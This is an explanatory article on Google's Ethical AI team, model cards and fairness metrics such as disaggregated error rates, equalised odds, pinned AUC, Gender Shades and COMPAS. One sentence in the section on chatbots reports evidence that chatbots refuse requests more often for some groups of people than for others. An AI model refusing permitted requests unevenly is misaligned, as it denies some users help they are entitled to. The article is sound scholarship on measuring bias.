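# Google's Ethical AI team and the practice of documenting AI models

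## The team, its place inside Google, and two ideas of AI risk

Google's Ethical AI team was a small research group that studied how machine-learning systems treat different groups of people, and how developers could test and document those systems before release. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who came from Microsoft, founded it in 2017. From September 2018 she led it with Timnit Gebru, whose research on errors in commercial face-analysis software had made her widely known earlier that year. The team is best known for the model card, a short document published with a trained model that states its intended use, its test results by group and its limits. Both leaders had left Google by February 2021. Google dismissed Mitchell, while Gebru and the company give different accounts of how Gebru left.

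In the same years, researchers at DeepMind, a London laboratory also owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, studied a different risk, that far more capable AI might one day kill people on a mass scale or escape human control. It is hard to tell which of these two efforts did more to change how companies build and release AI, partly because several other groups at Google also worked on fairness, and partly because Mitchell and Gebru did some of their most influential work outside Google or with outside collaborators.

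### Models, classifiers and test sets

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction. Engineers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a function that contains many adjustable numbers, feed it examples with the correct answers, and run a procedure that gradually changes the numbers until the predictions mostly match the answers. The trained model is likely to reproduce any imbalance in the examples.

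Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that the start-up Clarifai was building to detect pornography. The company trained it on pornographic images and, as harmless examples, stock photographs. Most of the people in the stock photographs were white, which was not true of the pornography, so the classifier was learning to treat dark skin as a sign of pornography. Deborah Raji, who noticed this while working at Clarifai, later wrote papers with Mitchell and Gebru.

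Developers evaluate a classifier on a test set, which consists of examples with known answers that they kept out of training. A classifier can score well on the whole set and still have a serious fault. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes this problem in a classifier for toxic comments developed by Jigsaw, an Alphabet unit. The classifier did well on its test set, and Jigsaw had even audited the labels that human raters gave the training comments, but users found that it flagged harmless comments because they contained words for a race, religion or gender. A second audit showed that most of the training comments with such words were labeled "toxic". A test set drawn from the same pool of comments has the same skew, so the overall score doesn't reveal the problem.

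A large language model is trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict words from the words around them, and in doing so it learns to answer questions, summarise and write. The prominent examples in 2020 were OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's BERT, which was already helping to power Google's search engine. Today's chatbots run on their successors. Language models differ from classifiers in a way that matters for the history of documentation. A smile detector has one job and every test photograph has a right answer, whereas people can use a language model for many different jobs, most of which have no set of right answers to test it against. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the model card, used two classifiers as its worked examples, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

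### How the team began

Mitchell trained in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. At Microsoft she worked on an app that described the world aloud to blind people, and the errors she saw there unsettled her. Simonite (2021) describes two in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. One system described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person", and a picture of a burning oil depot got the caption "great view".

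She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full-time. The company had published its first research paper on fairness a couple of weeks earlier, after months of internal debate about whether to address the subject publicly. Her first paper there was about making smile detection work across races and genders. She had chosen smiles partly because they seemed a cheerful topic, but she still sat through many rounds of meetings with lawyers.

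According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, the team began in 2017, when two colleagues who wanted to make Google's products more ethical asked Mitchell to become their manager. Google's profile of Mitchell also names her as the founder and gives the same year. Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the team, told Bloomberg that it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it and that the company had not been "feeling particularly magnanimous". Google's leadership adopted the team and later advertised it, but does not seem to have planned it.

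Gebru designed audio circuits at Apple, then earned a doctorate at Stanford in computer vision, the analysis of images by software. In 2017 she joined a research group at Microsoft, where she worked on the datasheet, a document that records why and how a dataset was made. While there, she also published a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT showing that commercial services for guessing gender from a face made far more errors on Black women than on white men. Both projects predate her arrival at Google, although people often associate them with the Google team.

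In December 2017, Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, two of Google's senior AI researchers, tried to recruit Gebru at a dinner held by Black in AI, a network she had helped found. Women who had worked at Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI laboratory, warned her against joining. She told Bloomberg that she didn't think Google was a great place when she took the job. The deciding factor was Mitchell's offer to share leadership of the team, and Gebru started in September 2018.

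### Size, disciplines and position

The Ethical AI team had "a dozen or so people", according to Simonite, and CNN Business' *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* also reports about a dozen. Metz counted ten in March 2021, roughly as expected after both leaders had left. Around then, a Google spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI", with more than 200 publications in the previous year. By Google's own count, then, the team was a small fraction of its staff in this field.

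The team stood out partly because of who worked there. Mitchell and Gebru lobbied executives for permission to hire sociologists and anthropologists alongside computer scientists. VentureBeat reports that the first sociologists joined in 2020, but they may have joined slightly earlier, since Metz calls Hanna a longtime member and Hanna presented the team's work on transparency at Stanford University's *Sociology Department Colloquium* (2020) in the first week of March. This mix of disciplines shaped the research. Besides making tools for engineers, members wrote papers that drew on critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how law and institutions sustain racial inequality, and asked whether developers should build certain systems at all.

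The team was part of Google Brain, which belonged to Google Research. Mitchell and Gebru reported to Bengio, who managed hundreds of people and reported to Dean. The team's main duty was to publish research, and its distance from the product divisions gave it freedom but reduced its leverage. When Mitchell wanted a product team to add a safeguard, she sometimes wrote the code herself, because Google did not regularly assign engineers to such work. Product teams accepted some of the team's advice and resisted some. Gebru told Bloomberg that if the team could not change Google from within, it would publish a paper and wait for outside attention to bring about change inside the company.

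### Google's other fairness work

Jigsaw, the maker of the toxic-comment classifier, is easy to confuse with the team because their people worked together. Lucy Vasserman's *Conversation—AI* describes Jigsaw as a unit within Alphabet that builds technology against online harassment, extremism, censorship and digital attacks. Jigsaw had its own fairness programme. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Dixon, Li and colleagues, lists Jigsaw as the affiliation of all five authors. Vasserman, one of the five, also co-wrote the nine-author model card paper, on which Raji's affiliation was the University of Toronto. Mitchell led the work on the model card and the team promoted it, but some contributors came from outside the team.

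People outside the Ethical AI team tested products. Google's short staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* credits Gennai with founding a product fairness testing team while she worked in Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of Google's services. Stanford Law School calls what is probably the same group the "Ethical ML team", and the name's similarity to "Ethical AI" has caused some misplaced credit.

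Gennai went on to found the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, which, unlike Mitchell's group, had a formal part in decisions. That June, Google had published its AI Principles, which commit the company to aims such as avoiding unfair bias. The original version also ruled out certain uses, including weapons. Six months later, when reviewers had handled more than 100 cases, Google described the review process. Responsible Innovation made the initial assessment of a project, senior experts from across Alphabet advised, and a council of executives took the hardest cases. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could ask for a review, and the council could order significant changes to a project or stop it.

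Google decided to sell face recognition only as a service that identifies celebrities for vetted media companies. Simonite reports that the Ethical AI team contributed to that decision. In its progress update, Google credits its internal reviews and a human rights assessment it commissioned from BSR, a nonprofit. Both accounts may well be true, but neither shows how much the team's advice influenced the decision.

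Besides Mitchell and Gebru's team, Google Research also had fairness groups for machine learning, computer vision and language, as well as engineers who built fairness products (Fortune, 2021). In February 2021, Google put ten such teams, including Ethical AI, under one vice president, Marian Croak.

### DeepMind before and after 2023

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but DeepMind was separate from Google for most of the period. Until the end of 2022, their parent company, Alphabet, reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", its heading for businesses apart from Google (*An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics*, 2023). So while Mitchell and Gebru ran their team, DeepMind's researchers worked for a sister company with its own chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

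In April 2023, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis told staff in the announcement *Google DeepMind* that the Brain team would leave Google Research and merge with DeepMind under Hassabis. Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, which now reported to another executive, James Manyika. A year later, Pichai moved the responsible AI teams in Research to Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models ...", as he wrote in *Building for our AI future*.

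Research on fairness was based mainly at Google and research on catastrophic risk mainly at DeepMind, but the division was not strict. DeepMind had an ethics research effort under its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and in 2019 it helped sponsor an academic conference on fairness that Gebru co-organised.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, stereotyping, loss of privacy and environmental damage. For example, in June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software engineer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had sorted more than 80 pictures of a Black friend into a folder labelled "gorillas", and a screenshot was enough to prove it.

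Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, large-scale disruption or loss of human control. A common example is a model that gives someone with little scientific training enough help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Nobody wants to wait for a proven case, so researchers test what a model can do and argue about what the results imply outside the laboratory. This leaves more room for dispute than a proven case would.

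The two kinds of risk overlap, and the labels don't establish which deserves more attention. A model that finds flaws in software can help a thief today and might help someone shut down a power grid later. People in the field still took sides. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," Gebru wrote on Facebook after a conference in 2016. She worried that an insular profession would make products that benefited a few people and harmed many.

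### Four kinds of practical effect

Whether this work or DeepMind's changed more in practice depends on what one counts as a change, and at least four things could count.

It is easiest to observe how many developers publish the proposed kind of document. By 2020, Google could name OpenAI, Salesforce and the cross-industry Partnership on AI as adopters of model cards.

Google released a toolkit that year which fills in many fields of a model card automatically, from records that the software keeps during development. A card therefore takes less work to produce, but the toolkit can't supply error rates by skin type if nobody has run the test, and a developer can leave such results out and still call the document a model card. Developers could widely adopt model cards and still report very little of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted to see.

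Ethics work can also lead a company to alter, restrict, delay or drop a product or feature. Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, used to refer to an engineer as "he" in its suggestions. A member of the Ethical AI team raised this with an engineer on the project, and after further conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The change involved no form, so an outsider counting model cards would have missed it. Such changes affect users most directly but are the hardest to trace, because companies seldom publish their reasons and several groups may have pushed for the same change.

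Law can bind a company after the employees who argued for a practice have left, but it often comes about indirectly. Metz describes how Buolamwini and Gebru's face-analysis study contributed to a backlash against the technology, and how Microsoft, one of the companies that had done badly in the study, a year later backed a Washington State bill that required public notices and, for searches for particular people, a court order. The bill passed, though Microsoft did not back other legislation with stronger protections. Gebru had done the research before she joined Google, so the law is an effect of work on present harms but hardly of the Ethical AI team.

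## Measuring whether a model works equally well for different groups

Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to test a model separately on each group of people or each condition, a practice called disaggregated evaluation, to show whom its errors affect. Choosing which errors to compare and deciding who belongs to which group are much harder than the arithmetic.

### Four error rates

Some classifiers answer yes or no, such as those that flag toxic comments. Researchers call a yes "positive" even when it is bad news for the person concerned. Comparing the answers with the truth gives four counts, which make up the confusion matrix.

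| | Classifier answers yes | Classifier answers no |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth is yes** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Truth is no** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Four error rates follow from these counts, depending on what one divides by.

- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP/(FP + TN), the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is FN/(FN + TP), the share of toxic comments that it misses.
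- The false discovery rate is FP/(FP + TP), the share of flagged comments that are harmless.
- The false omission rate is FN/(FN + TN), the share of unflagged comments that are toxic.

These rates can differ greatly for the same classifier. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are toxic and the false positive rate is 5%. The classifier then flags 495 harmless comments, so even if it catches every toxic one, more than 80% of the comments it flags are harmless. Different people also care about different rates. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operators want few false negatives and the people being watched want few false positives. They recommend that developers report all four rates and explain which they prioritized.

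Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows the threshold used.

### *Gender Shades* and intersectional groups

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a face-analysis study, is probably the best-known disaggregated evaluation. The study was not done at Google, and Google had no public gender classifier for them to test.

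Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to know how well commercial services could tell from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Existing test sets were of little use, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. They instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

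| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

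Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but almost all of these errors were on women. Its error rate for darker-skinned men was only 0.7%, slightly lower than for lighter-skinned men. Testing gender and skin type separately would have missed this and suggested a general problem with darker skin.

Groups that combine two or more characteristics are called intersectional, a term from legal scholarship. Mitchell and colleagues describe the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

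The error rates for women and men in *Gender Shades* appear to be the share of each group that the service got wrong, because they average almost exactly to the overall error rate when weighted by group size. The paper's tables can confuse readers because they define the error rate as 1 − PPV, where PPV (positive predictive value, or precision) is the share of yes answers that are correct. That definition would make it a false discovery rate.

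The study provides stronger evidence for the gap than for its cause. Portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were more uniform. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. But they acknowledged that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) summarises later experiments in which Muthukumar and colleagues found that skin type by itself had minimal effect, which supports this caution. The cause affects what a vendor should fix, but the services were less accurate for darker-skinned women whatever the cause.

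### Fairness criteria and why they conflict

A fairness criterion is a mathematical condition that a model must meet to count as fair in one sense. One of the simplest, demographic parity, requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another, as long as the acceptance rates matched. And if the groups repay loans at different rates, even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would violate it.

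Hardt and his co-authors proposed conditions on error rates instead. Equalised odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in every group. Formally, the prediction must be independent of group membership given the true outcome. Equality of opportunity is weaker, requiring only equal false negative rates. Here a positive is the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan, so the condition gives people who would repay the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group. When a positive prediction is undesirable, as when a comment is flagged as toxic, the corresponding protection is an equal false positive rate.

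A perfect classifier satisfies both conditions. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust an imperfect one after training by setting a different threshold for each group. Achieving equalised odds may also require making some decisions at random.

Another plausible requirement is predictive parity, which means that a yes is equally likely to be correct in every group. A classifier usually can't satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds. For example, groups A and B might each have 1,000 people, with 500 actual positives in A and 200 in B. A classifier with 80% precision and a 20% false negative rate in both groups would have a false positive rate of 20% in A but 5% in B, which violates equalised odds.

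| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is yes | 500 | 200 |
| True positives (80% of these) | 400 | 160 |
| False positives (one for every four true positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Truth is no | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Someone in group A for whom the right answer is no is four times as likely to get a wrong yes as such a person in group B, although the classifier's precision and false negative rate are identical. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

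FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the prevalence, or base rate, the share of the group for whom the true answer is yes. PPV, FNR and FPR are the group's precision, false negative rate and false positive rate. The formula follows from counting the false positives in a group of N people. The true answer is yes for pN of them, and the classifier correctly identifies pN × (1 − FNR) of those. For each of these true positives there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, because precision determines the ratio of wrong to right yeses. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people for whom the true answer is no gives the false positive rate.

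This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If p differs between groups while PPV and FNR are equal, FPR must also differ. The only exception for a useful classifier is when it makes no false positives.

The conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given that difference, even if high-risk ratings were equally reliable and COMPAS missed the same share of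 reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

Which criterion in the formula to relax depends on what people do with the prediction. If a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended receive heavier penalties on average in one group than in the other. Other risk scores direct supervision and help to high-risk people, for whom a high rating may be closer to a benefit.

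### Pinned AUC

Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gives each comment a score, and a website may choose its own threshold or sort comments by score. Developers often summarise such a model's performance by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

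An AUC computed within one group can miss a serious bias, as Dixon and colleagues showed with an invented example. Their model gives every comment containing the word "short" too high a toxicity score. Among those comments, the toxic ones still mostly score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall" or "average". But harmless comments with "short" score higher than many toxic comments without it, so no single threshold works for both groups.

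Pinned AUC is meant to detect this. It mixes comments from one group with an equal number from the whole test set and computes the AUC of the mixture. In the example, it falls to 0.79 for "short" and stays at 0.84 for the other words. To test real classifiers, Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 artificial comments, half of them toxic, by inserting identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" into the same harmless and hateful sentences. The method needs no information about who wrote a comment.

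A year later, Jigsaw researchers reported a weakness in their own measure, pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons between toxic and harmless comments, some within the group or the wider set and some across them. The weights depend on how many comments of each kind the test set contains. When the researchers deleted half of the harmless comments with the word "gay" and changed nothing else, the pinned AUC of Jigsaw's first toxicity classifier for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the same classifier looked less biased.

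Harmless comments containing "gay" are also relatively scarce in real data, so pinned AUC would probably understate the bias that Jigsaw was trying to find. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) therefore recommends reporting the comparisons separately. One compares harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that don't, and a low value is a fairly direct sign that the model scores the harmless ones as too toxic. Mitchell and colleagues had used pinned AUC in their example card for the toxicity detector, but their test set was artificial and balanced, so the weakness didn't arise.

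### Small groups and uncertain labels

Each additional characteristic divides the test set into smaller groups. If Buolamwini and Gebru had combined six skin types with two genders and three age bands, their 1,270 portraits would have averaged about 35 per group. The South African portraits include only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and all three services classified every one of them correctly. A service with a true error rate of 10% would still have roughly a 6% chance of doing the same. The main finding is much more reliable, because IBM's 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women was measured on about 270 of them, which gives a margin of roughly six percentage points either way, while its error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%.

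Hardt and colleagues set this uncertainty aside to keep the theory simple, but a developer comparing real groups can't. Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals. In their example card for a smile detector, they calculate these by bootstrap resampling, repeatedly drawing random samples from the test set and measuring how much the error rates vary. An interval can show that a result is unreliable, but fixing that requires more data, and in 2018 test sets suitable for disaggregated evaluation were not yet common.

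Comparing groups also requires assigning people to them. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial labels because people who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. They assigned gender based on names, titles and appearance. They used two gender categories because the commercial services did, and acknowledged that this doesn't address transgender identities. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves, or stating clearly that the labels record how others perceived them.

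Hanna, the sociologist on the Ethical AI team, wrote *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) with Denton and two other Google researchers. The paper distinguishes several things that a record of someone's race might mean, including how the person identifies, which box they tick on a form and how strangers see them. These can differ for the same person, and they suit different questions. For example, the race that others see is relevant to discrimination, while self-identification is more useful for studying how people vote.

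The COMPAS data show how little developers may know about their labels. When Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, how the county had classified defendants by race, he didn't know. They also cite research finding that people who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to report a different race on later surveys. So a racial label can partly result from the inequality that researchers use it to measure.

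### The team's doubts about statistical fairness

Members of the team developed these measures while doubting that statistics alone could make a system fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that researchers who studied school and employment tests had already tried to define fairness statistically. That work began after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers started asking whether the tests were unfair to Black candidates. In 1971, Richard Darlington showed that several fairness criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, the same condition as equality of opportunity, and two other researchers considered equalised odds in 1976.

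The work then largely stopped. Researchers could not agree on when one criterion was preferable to another, and Cole later wrote that the field had found no generally accepted way to determine whether a test was fair. In 1981, the United States Employment Service began ranking test-takers within their own ethnic group, which became so controversial that Congress banned it in 1991. The group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues are similar, and could well meet similar opposition in hiring.

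Hutchinson and Mitchell concluded that machine-learning researchers should study what causes unfairness and state the values behind their criteria. They also wanted fairness assessments to cover how people use a model. Dixon and colleagues show why use matters with the example of a classifier that wrongly gives high toxicity scores to comments containing "gay". A website that deletes high-scoring comments will silence people who use the word. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same comments may appear sooner than others.

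Hanna and colleagues went further, objecting that fairness criteria treat race as a fixed attribute of individuals and racial groups as interchangeable. An equation that compares error rates stays the same if one swaps the groups' names, even though the groups have different histories and positions in society. Equal error rates can therefore leave in place the unequal treatment behind the data. They still thought developers should measure differences between groups, and distinguished disaggregated evaluation, which describes such differences, from criteria that developers treat as an ideal to meet. They asked researchers to explain how and why they chose their racial categories, and to collect more than one measure of race where possible.

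This is a persuasive account of what the numbers don't measure, but it is less helpful to an engineer deciding whether a particular model is good enough to launch. Error rates can show that the model fails one group much more often than another, although they can't prove that it is fair.

### Chatbots and image generators

Measures based on a confusion matrix require correct answers, which most uses of a chatbot, such as writing a story about a nurse, don't have. Image generators raise a similar difficulty. An evaluator could compare the share of women in generated pictures of chief executives with their share among actual executives or among all adults, and choosing between these is a value judgment.

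Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that fairness results for such models are rarely comparable because they depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. They cite research in which replacing "a person" with "one person" in a prompt changed the demographic mix of the people that two image generators produced. The same prompt can also give different outputs each time. Another model, a list of keywords or a human rater must then judge the outputs, and that judge may be biased too. There is also evidence that chatbots refuse requests more often for some groups than for others, which an evaluator will overlook if they discard refusals as missing data.

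To demonstrate the problem, Vladimirova and colleagues tested one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 320 prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They ran each prompt ten times, using two settings for output randomness. The prompts asked for four kinds of text, and for each kind they measured how often stereotype keywords appeared for each of the four groups. The highest rate for any group was 23% in stories, 13% in reports of workplace incidents, 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants and 4% in personnel memos. With a 5% threshold, an evaluator would flag the model after testing only stories but pass it after testing only memos.

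The evaluators found stereotyping in 46 of 200 stories and 8 of 200 memos, a difference too large to be chance. The applicant descriptions and memos fall on opposite sides of the 5% line, but only five texts separate them, and rerunning a fixed set of prompts with different random seeds moved the overall figure between 9.4% and 12.5%. All four groups exceeded 5% in the stories and none did in the memos. This shows that the choice of prompt changed how much stereotyping the evaluators found, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model treated one group worse than another.

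Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card, a document that would accompany a generative model or any published claim to have made one fairer. It has eight mandatory fields:

1. the model version, and how the product differs from the underlying model
2. its intended uses
3. the harms that the evaluation covers
4. the groups and intersectional groups tested, and how the evaluators defined them
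5. the prompts, randomness settings and treatment of refusals
6. the measures, the scoring method and the threshold for passing
7. the steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects
8. the plan for monitoring after release

The fifth field is the main addition to earlier kinds of documentation, which include much less guidance on reporting tests of open-ended output.

One objection to the proposal is that biased training data and careless deployment cause the harm, so developers should work on those instead of on another form. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that without a stable test, nobody can tell whether better data helped or the model just started refusing more requests. They also address the objection that companies will treat the card as a formality, replying that it standardises what developers disclose and leaves open what counts as fair. That is true but only partly answers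 the objection because, as they concede, a developer can still pick flattering prompts. A company that tested its model only on personnel memos could fill in every field truthfully and report a clean result, and the problem would be found only if someone else asked the model for a story.

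## What a model card and a datasheet contain

Error rates for each group help people outside a company only if the company publishes them in a form that others can find and compare. For this purpose, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. They posted the proposal in 2018 and presented it at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019.

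"Model Cards for Model Reporting" supports its proposal with examples from older industries. Crash testers began using dummies with typically female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Clinical trials that enrolled only men led to drug overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results to be broken down by age, race and gender. Machine learning had no comparable standard tests and no standard format for reporting the tests developers ran.

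### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections, which developers can adapt to the model.

A model card opens with model details, such as who built the model, when, which version it is and where to send questions. The developer's name helps readers spot conflicts of interest, and the date shows which techniques and data were available. Engineers probably need the version number most, because it lets them match a known bug to the right release and avoid relying on test results for a version the developer has since replaced.

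The intended use section lists the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea partly from warning labels on food and toys. The developer might warn against using a classifier on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Organisations choosing a model need this section most, since they might otherwise apply the model to a task that only resembles the one it suits.

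The factors section covers anything that might make the model work better in some cases than in others, including groups of people, instruments and surroundings. A face detector's accuracy may depend on the camera lens, for example, and is often lower in dim light or humid air. The developer lists the factors that are likely to matter and those they tested, and explains any difference. A developer without test photographs labelled by skin type is therefore supposed to say so, whereas an ordinary technical report could leave the subject out.

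In the metrics section, developers say which measures they chose and why, which threshold they used, and how they estimated uncertainty. This makes it harder to pick a flattering threshold without readers noticing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a slider to online cards so readers can see the error rates at other thresholds. The same approach works for models that don't answer yes or no. For example, a developer of speech recognition software could compare the share of words it gets wrong for different groups of speakers.

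The evaluation data section identifies the test set and explains why it was chosen. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to include difficult cases and to use public test sets so that other people could repeat the test. For example, if a model is meant for a workplace where the staff are all similar, testing it on similar people would show how it performs on a normal day, but the developer should also test it on children, elderly people and others who might walk in.

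Ideally, the training data section has the same level of detail. It helps readers guess which biases the model may have picked up.

The quantitative analyses are the core of the proposal. Developers report each measure for every group separately and for combinations of groups, such as older women, to catch gaps like the one *Gender Shades* found. They add confidence intervals where possible, so that readers don't mistake a chance difference between small groups for a real one.

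This demand is hard to meet in a document of one or two pages. Two genders and two age bands make four combinations, so a developer who reports four error rates for each must include 16 numbers. Adding six skin types would raise that to 96.

In the ethical considerations section, developers say whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it might be used for decisions about health or safety, who it could harm, and what they did to reduce the risk. If they considered the risks but couldn't determine them, they should say so. The most likely readers of this section are policymakers and people the model affects. The final section, caveats and recommendations, covers anything else, such as groups missing from the test set and further tests to run.

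Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek a remedy. This seems optimistic, since a rejected job applicant would first have to find out that a model was involved, and which one.

### The smile detector

One of the two example cards describes a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018. They adapted a face-recognition neural network to decide whether the person in a photograph was smiling. They recommended it for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, finding smiling photographs and describing images to blind people. They ruled out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only what a face looked like.

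The researchers trained and tested the detector on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA's annotators had labelled each person by appearance as male or not male and as young or old. With a score above 0.5 counted as a smile, all four error rates were between 4% and 14%.

The breakdown by group showed a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so the detector was wrong more often when it reported a smile on an older man. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning that the detector missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse audience, and suggested training it further with more pictures of older men.

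The false discovery rate depends partly on how many people in a group are smiling, so a high rate for older men doesn't necessarily mean that the detector reads their faces less well. Suppose that in every group the detector reports a smile on 5% of unsmiling faces and misses 10% of smiles. If half of a group is smiling, about 5% of the reported smiles are wrong. If only 30% are smiling, over 11% are wrong. Reporting all four rates, as the card does, lets a reader work out how much of the gap comes from the detector and how much from the photographs.

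The card has no results by skin type because CelebA had no such labels. *Gender Shades* had just shown how much these results can matter, and two of the card's authors, Gebru and Raji, worked on this problem. The card lists the missing labels under caveats and describes an ideal test set that would also record skin type, camera and lighting. Someone who wants to use the detector on darker-skinned people still doesn't know how often it will fail. Training and testing on celebrities is another weakness, because ordinary people's photographs may be quite different. Mitchell and colleagues called CelebA a basic proof of concept.

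### The toxicity classifier, versions 1 and 5

The other example card covers Jigsaw's Perspective API, an online service that was already in public use. Websites send it comments and get back a score for how likely people are to find each one toxic. The card recommends the service for helping human moderators and giving people feedback as they write. It advises against fully automated moderation and against judging particular individuals.

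Outsiders had already found that Perspective gave some embarrassing scores. It rated "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic and "I am a man" as one of the least toxic phrases, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Jigsaw's own slides, hosted by the conference organiser Data Council, show that a naively trained model gives a toxicity score of 0.82 to the announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival.

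Dixon and colleagues measured the imbalance in training data behind such errors. They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

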